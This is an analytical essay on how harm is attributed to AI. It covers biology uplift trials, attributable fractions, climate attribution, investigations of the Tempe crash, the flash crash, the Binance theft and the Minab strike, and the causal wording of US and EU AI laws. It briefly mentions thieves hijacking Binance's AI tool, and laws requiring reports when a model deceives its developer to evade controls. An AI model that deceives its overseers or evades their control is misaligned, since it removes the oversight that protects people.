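Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on laboratory tasks that stood in for skills someone might misuse. Of these, 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

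Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the result could hide a real effect in either direction. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By the formula for the attributable fraction, the models would account for about 30% of the successes among people who had them. The corresponding interval runs from below zero, which would mean the models reduced success, to 62%.

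The models did seem to help people get started. Those who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But participants were poor judges of how they would have done in the other group. Over the eight weeks, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that they had. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing effects to a system based on what users say it did for them.

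A computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found much larger effects. It tested 57 novices on biology questions and coding tasks, and models made them 4.16 times as accurate. The two results are compatible, because answering questions on a screen is much closer to what language models do than handling laboratory equipment is. Neither is an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, which also depends on how many people would try to cause one.

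The choice of control group determines what AI is compared with. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so a group with "only the internet" may be using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting benchmark tests of models' chemical and biological dangers, also lists problems with uplift studies. It suggests that researchers may need to keep the control group off some search engines and websites. It also warns that participants can use commercial models after hours, and may try less hard than a determined attacker would. Hong and colleagues blocked models on the study's computers and network. Four people in the internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI elsewhere, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

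The size of the uplift also depends on the comparison. In one trial listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 multiplied performance by 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70. If both figures come from the same control group, Opus 4 multiplies performance by only about 1.5 for someone who already has Sonnet 4. The share of performance attributable to Opus 4 is 60% compared with no model and 33% compared with Sonnet 4.

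*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to use one version of the model throughout a study, and to treat the result as evidence about the model, people and task studied. Hong and colleagues' figure of 1.4 applies to the models of mid-2025, which their makers have since replaced with stronger ones.

### Wars that AI brings forward

An uplift study ends on a set date and counts anything that would have happened later as not having happened. This matters a great deal for catastrophes, because AI might only bring forward a war that was coming anyway. Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases. They distinguish the excess fraction, which is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred in the period without a given factor, from the etiologic fraction, which also includes cases that the factor only hastened.

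Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Within twenty years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and a perfect unexposed comparison group shows that 18 would have done so without the radiation. Two different biological explanations fit these numbers. Radiation may have caused leukaemia in six men by damaging their bone marrow and had no effect on the others. Or it may have brought all 24 cases forward by five years. In that case, the six men who fell ill in the last five years would otherwise have stayed healthy until after the twenty-year period, and the other 18 would still have fallen ill within it, but later.

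| | Radiation caused six cases | Radiation hastened every case |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in twenty years | 24 | 24 |
| Cases expected without radiation | 18 | 18 |
| Excess fraction | 25% | 25% |
| Etiologic fraction | 25% | 100% |

Even a study of a million soldiers would not show which explanation is true, because the total number of cases would be the same under both. We could tell only by knowing how radiation causes leukaemia. In a lawsuit, the choice of explanation would determine whether the court finds that radiation harmed a quarter of the sick men or all of them.

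The same ambiguity affects the joint route of the worked example. Suppose that in 2 of the 5 disasters on this route, the crisis would have continued without AI and ended in war a year later, still within the period. Removing AI would then prevent the other 3 and the 2 on the autonomous route, so AI's excess fraction is 50%. But AI played a part in all 7, so its etiologic fraction is 70%. The two figures were equal before only because the example assumed that no war on the joint route would have happened without AI.

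Such wars may be common. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, show that cases which would have happened anyway are more frequent when different sets of causes share a component. In their example, each condition affects 40% of people. Completing two separate sets of causes requires three conditions, which coincide in 6.4% of people, but if the sets share a condition, only two are needed, and these coincide in 16%. The joint route and the no-AI route share the political crisis, so a state in a crisis bad enough for the first is already part of the way along the second.

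The excess fraction also depends on the length of the period. Greenland and Robins illustrate this with rabies. Among Americans born in 1860, rabies killed practically everyone who developed it, so its etiologic fraction for death is 100%. But even without rabies, all of them would have died within 120 years of infection, so the excess fraction over that period is zero. An assessor who thinks some war is inevitable will likewise find that AI's excess fraction shrinks as the period gets longer.

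The etiologic fraction has the opposite fault. If a machine gun kills a soldier, the fraction counts the death the same whether a shell would have killed him ten seconds later or he would have lived another seventy years. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins recommend measuring the time lost, such as years of life. For AI and war, that would mean years of peace lost. By this measure, AI does almost no harm if it brings a war forward by a weekend but a great deal if it brings one forward by thirty years, especially since diplomats might have used those years to prevent it.

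### Simulating a world without the cause

Climate scientists face a similar question after every heatwave, and they have a method for comparison worlds that nobody can observe. They run climate models many times with today's greenhouse gases and many times without human emissions, and count how often each simulated world produces an event at least as extreme as the real one. If P₁ is the event's probability with warming and P₀ its probability without, then:

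**Fraction of attributable risk = 1 − P₀/P₁**

Epidemiologists call this the attributable fraction for an exposed population. In the worked example, P₁ is 10 in 1,000 and P₀ is 3 in 1,000, which gives 70% again. The first well-known use was for the European heatwave of summer 2003. According to Carbon Brief's *The evolving science of ‘extreme weather attribution’*, researchers concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a heatwave, so the fraction was very likely at least 50%.

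The share of a single event attributed to a cause depends on whether the researcher measures the event's severity or its likelihood. After the Russian heatwave of 2010, one team judged it largely natural and another found a significant human influence. The National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016) explains that the first team had studied how hot it was and the second how likely it was. Warming had added little to the temperature, but a heatwave of that size would come about once in 33 years in the climate of the 2000s and once in 99 years in that of the 1960s. Warming since the 1960s therefore accounts for 67% of the heatwave's probability in the 2000s. The share is measured against the 1960s, not against a world without any warming. An assessor could reach the same two conclusions about AI if it made a war slightly bloodier and three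 times as likely.

The fraction is also a poor guide to events that are almost impossible without the cause. If AI raises the chance of some disaster from one in a million to one in 100,000, its fraction is 90%. If AI raises the chance to one in 100, the fraction is 99.99%, although the disaster is a thousand times more likely than in the first case. The probabilities with and without AI therefore belong next to the percentage.

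Climate scientists can do this because their models rest on physics and can be checked against long weather records. The method is less reliable where either is missing. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) reports the highest confidence for extreme heat and cold, and the lowest for events such as tornadoes, which most global models cannot reproduce. It describes the attribution of health and economic damage as an emerging field.

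For war, researchers have used expert opinion instead of this method. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, asked experts to judge how far climate had contributed to past conflicts. The experts agreed that it had some effect and that other causes, such as poverty and weak states, mattered substantially more. But their estimates of its contribution ranged from 2 or 3% to 20%, according to the website New Security Beat. *Climate, peace, and conflict* explains why the links are hard to trace. A drought may drive people to another region, where their arrival contributes to violence years later. At each step, governments and migrants make choices that no physical model covers.

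The geographer Mike Hulme objects in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* that Mach and colleagues also shifted the comparison, by blurring the effect of climate, which includes ordinary droughts, with the effect of climate change. People can easily make the same mistake about AI and war by attributing to a new AI system all the effects of fast missiles and computerised warning, which armed forces had decades earlier.

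An assessor of the joint route could probably simulate its early steps. In exercises, some officers could have five minutes to handle a false alarm and others twenty minutes to handle the same one, and the difference in their mistakes would measure the effect of having less time. Whether a president would then launch is a question for expert judgment, like the one Mach and colleagues asked, and the answers would probably vary at least as widely.

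### Disasters that AI prevents

Warming makes some extremes, such as severe cold, less likely, and AI might also make some wars less likely. Suppose the state in the nuclear example also uses AI to analyse satellite images, and this catches false alarms that would otherwise have started wars. Without that analysis, the no-AI route would have a risk of 5 in 1,000 instead of 3. Removing all AI would eliminate the risk of 7 in 1,000 on the AI routes but add 2 in 1,000 to the no-AI route, so the total risk would fall from 10 in 1,000 to 5. AI's gross contribution is 7 in 1,000 and its net contribution is 5.

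If the satellite analysis prevented 9 disasters instead of 2, a world without AI would have 12 disasters in every 1,000 runs. AI would still cause 7, but its net contribution would be −2. The formula gives −20%, which makes no sense as a share. According to the National Academies' 2016 report, the fraction was not designed for falling risks, and if researchers set it to zero in those cases, a summary of many events gives a biased picture of human influence. A list of AI-caused disasters has the same bias because it leaves out the wars that AI prevented.

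The net figure can also mislead because a government can keep some AI systems and remove others. In the version where the satellite analysis prevents 2 disasters, the state could keep it and scrap only the systems behind the two AI routes. The risk would then fall to 3 in 1,000, compared with 5 in 1,000 if it removed all the AI systems. To find that option, the assessor needs separate figures for the harms and benefits, and needs to know which system produces each.

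### When everyone is exposed

Comparisons between people work only if some of them are unexposed. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose illustrated this in 1985 with smoking. If everybody smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers would find no difference in smoking between people with lung cancer and people without it. They would find differences only in susceptibility and conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

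AI may soon leave researchers without an unexposed group for comparison, as would happen if every nuclear-armed state installed much the same system. Rose proposed comparing whole populations, but a technology that spreads worldwide within a few years may soon leave no population unexposed. Researchers could still compare the present with the past, though wars, weapons and governments will have changed in the meantime. Even a control group that agrees to do without AI becomes less useful, because people who have relied on it for years may have lost skills that their predecessors had.

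Climate scientists have no planet without warming to compare with ours. According to the National Academies' 2016 report, some argue that it makes little sense to ask whether warming affected a particular storm, since every storm now happens in a warmer world. Researchers can still ask how warming has changed the odds of such a storm, but this requires either a good model of a world without warming or records from before the warming.

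### Evidence that would narrow the choice

Better records would reduce some of the uncertainty about what would have happened without the AI system. Purchasing documents can establish what a buyer would have used instead. If an armed force was going to retire its old software anyway, that software is the wrong comparison. Rival bids show what the next-best system was and how it differed.

Uplift studies could give one group the tools available on a fixed date, another the best model already on sale, and a third the new model. A single trial would then measure both the marginal risk of a release and the total increase in risk since the fixed date. In military exercises, researchers could provide the same AI recommendations to all officers but give some officers twenty minutes and others five, to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of time pressure.

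The effect of slower adoption is easiest to study while adoption is uneven. If allied states install similar systems in different years, researchers can compare their near misses before and after each installation, but only until every state has one. To estimate how many wars AI merely hastens, they would need records of similar crises in which nobody launched, including how long each lasted and whether fighting broke out later.

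To separate an AI system's gross contribution from its net contribution, researchers need a log of the false alarms it raised and those it caught. Armed forces seldom publish their near misses, so outside researchers may have to rely on what a later inquiry releases.

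## What investigations of real disasters have established about AI's part

People who investigate real disasters have to judge what would have happened without a particular machine, though nobody can observe that alternative. How well they can do this depends largely on who kept the records and who was allowed to read them. In 2010, automated trading helped cause a brief plunge in the American stock market, and in 2018 an automated test car killed a pedestrian. In 2026, thieves used a cryptocurrency exchange's own AI tool to help rob it, and American missiles hit an Iranian school during a campaign that relied heavily on AI.

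### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report in November 2019. The report could be unusually exact because the car had recorded what its sensors detected and how the software interpreted it, and a camera inside had filmed the operator.

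| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Laser sensors detect her, and the software classifies her as "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as unknown and plans to steer around her |
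| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and starts to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar detected Herzberg some 110 metres away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever its classification of her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not recognise that she was walking into the car's lane. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay before emergency braking because they were worried about false alarms. They had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while their system was driving.

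The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also said that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona had supervised testing too loosely. The finding covers the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian only indirectly, through Uber's risk assessment.

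Engineers could use the records to apply the but-for test to the machine as well as to the people. Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a later version of its software, which identified her as a pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before the impact, early enough to brake. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. So the software, the disabled braking system and the distracted operator all seem to pass the test.

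The software was steering until the last fiftieth of a second, so an assessor using the direct-cause rule would attribute the death to the machine. The NTSB, in its probable cause, instead named the person who was supposed to be supervising it. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. These outcomes fit the experiments in which people blamed the machine less when both it and the human had made mistakes.

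The evidence left open how independent the operator's mistake was. People who monitor a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. No log can show whether a second person would have looked up in time, or whether the operator would have picked up her phone in an ordinary car.

### The flash crash of 2010

The programs involved in the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 followed fixed rules and were not AI in today's sense, but they acted faster than anyone could supervise. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, already down more than 300 points, fell about 600 more in five minutes, then regained most of those 600 within twenty minutes. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades in individual shares that had gone through at absurd prices.

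In September 2010, two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. According to the report, a fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. on May 6 to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

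The exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28, and prices then steadied and rose. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 or so during the recovery, so its order can't have been enough by itself to make prices collapse. The exchange's owner, CME Group, also objected that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's volume in that contract.

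It was harder to determine whether the fast traders triggered the fall or amplified it. Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues tried to do so with the exchange's audit trail, which showed each trade and the account behind it. They compared 6 May with the three days before. In an early version of *The Flash Crash*, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the volatility worse by their response to the selling. In the more restrained version that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2017, they found that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

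Both conclusions could be true. A firm that always sells quickly when the price starts to drop does little harm on a quiet day, but much more when a huge seller is in the market. The audit trail records what every account did, but it can't show how far prices would have fallen without the fast traders, because other people would have traded differently too.

In 2015, five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. The CFTC alleged that his program had placed between 20% and 29% of all the sell orders waiting in the market for that contract, and that these orders had contributed to the imbalance before the crash. He had turned the program off about five minutes before the low. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, so no trial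 tested whether he had helped to cause the crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin analysed the market's order data in 2017 and thought it highly unlikely that he had. They attributed the crash to market conditions and the way the fund company's program carried out its order.

The 2010 report does not mention Sarao, although the exchange's data included his orders. Good records did not guarantee a complete list of causes, but they let other researchers check and add to the official account years later. The regulators had also struggled to combine trading records from many exchanges, and in 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build a single audit trail.

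### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Binance's own investigation found that the thieves had prepared for months, conducted sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool, according to a Futurism report that month.

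In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new thing about the theft was that the AI tool belonged to Binance, and that every other step could have been done without AI.

Segal's argument is about novelty and leaves the causal question open. AI passes the but-for test if it was necessary at even one step. If the thieves could only have reached the money through the hijacked tool, the theft would not have happened without AI, even if everything else was old-fashioned fraud. If they had another way in, the tool may only have saved them time. They might have found one, since the FBI blamed the same group for taking about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and those thieves got in by tampering with the wallet software that Bybit used.

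Binance's own logs should show what the tool was allowed to do, and whether an ordinary employee's account with the same permissions would have served the thieves as well. Binance also has a lot to lose from the answer. It could attribute the theft to a clever attack on a new technology, or admit that it gave the tool too much access, and other companies would take quite different precautions depending on which explanation they accepted. The FBI's finding is about who committed the theft, so it doesn't help to choose between the two.

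### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated the two by 2016, and that the school later had its own public entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls.

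AP (2026) reconstructed the morning from interviews, videos and satellite images. Staff heard at about 9:40 that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when the missiles struck. Most of the accounts gathered by Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths, put the first hit between 11:15 and 11:30.

Iranian state media reported 168 deaths in the first days, and Iranian officials later said at least 175. In April the Minab prosecutor reduced the figure to 156, including 120 pupils. Iranian state television then gave 155, according to Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026). The breakdowns suggest the difference of one is a six-month-old foetus that the prosecutor had counted. Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children.

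The error began with an outdated record at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The record still labelled the school building as a military target, and officers at Central Command used the DIA's data to set the coordinates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst who flagged the building's changed status in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

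The military had a second chance to catch the mistake. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

The main AI system involved was the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines surveillance, sensor and intelligence data for commanders. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Washington Post, 2026) reports that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates while the Americans were planning the campaign. Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit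 more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

#### Did AI choose the school?

On the evidence so far, AI probably did not cause the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and that the mistake was more likely an ordinary human one. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the same view from former military officials, who said that the compound was probably on a target list the United States had built up over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. A similar error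 occurred in 1999, when outdated maps led the CIA to supply the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Albergotti goes further and thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. He may be right about a system that someone had set up to run such a search. But Maven took in data from many sources during the planning, and nobody has reported that it flagged this site as doubtful.

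Even if the compound had been on a list for years, Maven ranked targets and could have moved it up the queue to be hit on the first morning. The Washington Post's sources said that hundreds of locations were added to the target set in the last weeks before the war, but one source did not know whether the school was among them. Accounts of Claude's role also conflict. The Decoder credits it with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that it does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) described the military's exact use of Maven as unclear, and officials have said little publicly since then to clarify it.

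#### Would a slower process have caught the error?

In an essay for The Guardian, which Longreads (2026) summarises, Kevin T. Baker argues that the debate about Claude obscures the more important question. He says the military had set out to shorten the "kill chain", the steps between detecting something and destroying it, and that this left ample room for error. On his account, people wanted that speed, so pointing to human decisions does not clear the technology of blame for delivering it.

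Some of the reporting supports him. Three people who know how the military vets its targets told The Washington Post that the campaign's speed and scale may have kept older targets from being rechecked. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each strike. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions.

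A careful reviewer could also have found the analyst's note, the warnings in the databases and the new walls on the satellite images. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally recheck fixed targets in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new images of the site. His sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command used an optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target.

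The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. A longer process helps only if someone uses the extra time to check, and staff had about seven years to correct the record. They reviewed the site several times in those years, mostly long before anyone was in a hurry, and left the error in place. The administration then spent weeks planning the war. When the warnings came up, commanders read them, or could have, and went ahead.

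The Pentagon also had fewer people working to prevent civilian harm. The AP reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, slashed the office that worked on civilian protection, which stopped it updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Officials told The Intercept (2026) that Central Command's own team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) faults the way the Pentagon selects targets, and the closing of these programmes is part of her case. But she also thinks that bad data probably led to the strike and that AI spreads the results of bad data faster and more widely, which puts her closer to Baker than her title suggests.

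The officials' account and Baker's can both be right, because they answer different questions. Under the direct-cause rule, AI did not cause the strike, since people kept the record and approved the target. Under the looser standard that air accident investigators use, an AI-driven pace would be a contributing factor if it made the error less likely to be caught, which seems more likely than not. The but-for test requires estimating what would have happened without Maven. The United States would presumably still have gone to war with the compound on its list, but it might have hit fewer places on the first morning. Parents were already collecting their children, so a strike on the same building that evening would probably have killed far fewer people. AI could therefore have contributed to the number of deaths even if it had no part in the mistake. However, a naval base near the Strait of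 Hormuz might have been among the first targets at any pace.

#### An inquiry that nobody outside has read

American investigators have probably answered some of these questions already. By 11 March they had concluded that the United States was responsible, and one CNN source said that officials "knew within days how the mistake happened", according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, but Central Command kept it for further review. In *Letter re Minab 7.13.26* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Schiff, 25 senators asked in July for the full, unredacted text within a week, but they did not get it. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect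 publication before the 3 November elections. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

Cohen's sources described other departures from normal practice. Analysts, usually at the DIA, would normally carry out a full review of the intelligence after a strike like this one, but nobody had ordered one by early July. Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews. An American official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review, and that the delay was due to the number of failures and how far back they went. One source thought the Pentagon was doing damage control. The previous year, a DIA assessment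 had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

Trump has said he doesn't think there can be a conclusive report. Iran has also made independent investigation difficult by shutting down the internet on the first day of the war and keeping most foreign journalists out. Nearly everything the public knows about how the error happened therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their agency or a program they like.

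### What would settle the argument

| Case | Who investigated | What outsiders can check | The automated system's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Independent safety board | A published timeline of the car's data and two simulations | Clear: better software or working brakes would probably have saved Herzberg |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Regulators, then academics | Trading data, though only some researchers see the account behind each trade | Fairly clear as an amplifier, disputed in size |
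| Binance, 2026 | The victim, and the FBI | Summaries of the company's findings | One step known, its necessity unknown |
| Minab, 2026 | The military | Leaks, satellite images, lists of the dead | Choosing the school unlikely, removing checks plausible |

Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and they differ in other ways. A car crash is simpler than a war, and a market recorded to the millisecond is easier to study than an officer's judgement. Yet the Tempe case had as many contributing factors as many larger disasters, and the NTSB could still say a great deal about each. The 737 MAX investigators also had flight recorders, and they disagreed mostly about emphasis. In the Minab case, public disagreement is still about what happened.

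The most useful records for Minab probably exist. Maven's logs should show when the compound entered the target set, where its priority came from, and whether the system had access to the 2019 note. The target database should show who opened the entry and when. An approval record would identify who saw the warnings, how long they spent reviewing the site and what they knew about the school. Evidence that a reviewer opened the file for forty seconds among hundreds of others would support Baker's argument, but the pace of the campaign would seem a poor explanation if the reviewer had plenty of time and never opened it.

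Logs of one strike would still not show how often more time catches such errors. Investigators would need to know which targets reviewers approved, which they rejected, and how long they spent on each. They could also adapt the timed exercise for false alarms, giving analysts either two minutes or two hours with the original file on the compound, mixed in with others. If those with two hours found the school far more often, this would be direct evidence that a slower process could have prevented the strike, much as Volvo's simulation was for the brakes. The exercise requires analysts who don't know what happened in Minab, and they may be hard to find by now.

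The military would also have to look for its other mistakes. Cooper told senators in May that 13,629 munitions had led to one active civilian casualty investigation, while the officials who spoke to The Intercept expected hundreds of cases. Without those cases, nobody can compare this campaign's error rate with that of slower ones, and an assessor trying to determine whether AI made such strikes more common has only the school strike as evidence.

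## How laws and company safety rules define harm caused by AI

Laws that require companies to report AI disasters could give investigators some of the cases they lack. Lawmakers writing these laws have to decide which disasters count, and they often do so with a short causal phrase.

Current laws would mostly not cover the war in the nuclear example or the strike on Minab, so a civilian disaster is a better test of them. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that states use only for military purposes, and the California and New York laws exclude the lawful activity of the federal government.

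Suppose a criminal gang attacks a European electricity company in midwinter. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, writes much of the code. Gang members choose the target, correct the code and launch the attack. They could not have written the code themselves, though they might have found a specialist to hire. The company uses a different AI system to detect dangerous faults in its grid, and this system attributes the first abnormal readings to a broken sensor. The operator on duty, who is doing two people's work, accepts this explanation. The power stays off for a week and 3,000 people die.

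Under the direct-cause rule, this is a crime and not an AI disaster, but AI probably counts as a cause under the but-for test, possibly twice, through the gang's model and the grid company's system.

### "Materially contribute" in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

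That phrase allows for other causes, so it seems to fit the joint route in the worked example. But the incident must also take one of the forms listed in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025): the model helps someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without "meaningful human oversight", or evades its developer's control.

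The blackout is therefore probably not a catastrophe under SB 53 because gang members directed the attack, even though the model contributed to 3,000 deaths. It would count if they had given the model a goal and left it to do the rest. The creator of the Manifold question drew almost the same line. If the disaster in the worked example were a civilian one, SB 53 would count only the autonomous route, 2 of the 10, although its causal phrase alone would suggest 7.

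The law also lets a developer leave out the risk from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). This is a but-for test that compares the model's answer with what people could learn without any foundation model. The answer does not count if the gang could have got much the same information from a library or a search engine, but the developer can't rely on the fact that a rival's chatbot would have provided it. A second exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, provided that the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion seems redundant, because such harm would not meet the definition anyway.

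New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amended act uses the same definition as California, and Davis Polk lists much the same exclusions. The original bill covered harm to at least 100 people that a developer's model had "caused or materially enabled", according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that bill as narrower than California's because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

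Both states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", with different causal wording. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists among these a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". "Causing" is stricter than "contribute", but one injury is enough. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. So the states collect reports of some near misses, but only those in which the AI system itself misbehaved. Developers would not have to report a near miss in which a system worked as intended but hurried someone into a mistake.

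Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York.

### "Directly or indirectly" in Europe

Under the EU AI Act, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" grave harm, such as a single death or severe and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *Article 73* (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the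 limit falls to two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death, and a reasonable suspicion that AI was a cause is enough to require a report.

The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on these terms in September 2025. The incident must be a cause, or likely cause, of the harm. The Commission gives misclassifications, drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents. It does not want companies to draw a strict line between an incident and a malfunction.

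The blackout clearly counts under the Act, which treats AI safety components in the electricity supply as high-risk. The system misclassified the readings, and the word "indirectly" covers harm that happened because an operator relied on the system. The provider would have to report the blackout even if it thought the gang was mostly to blame.

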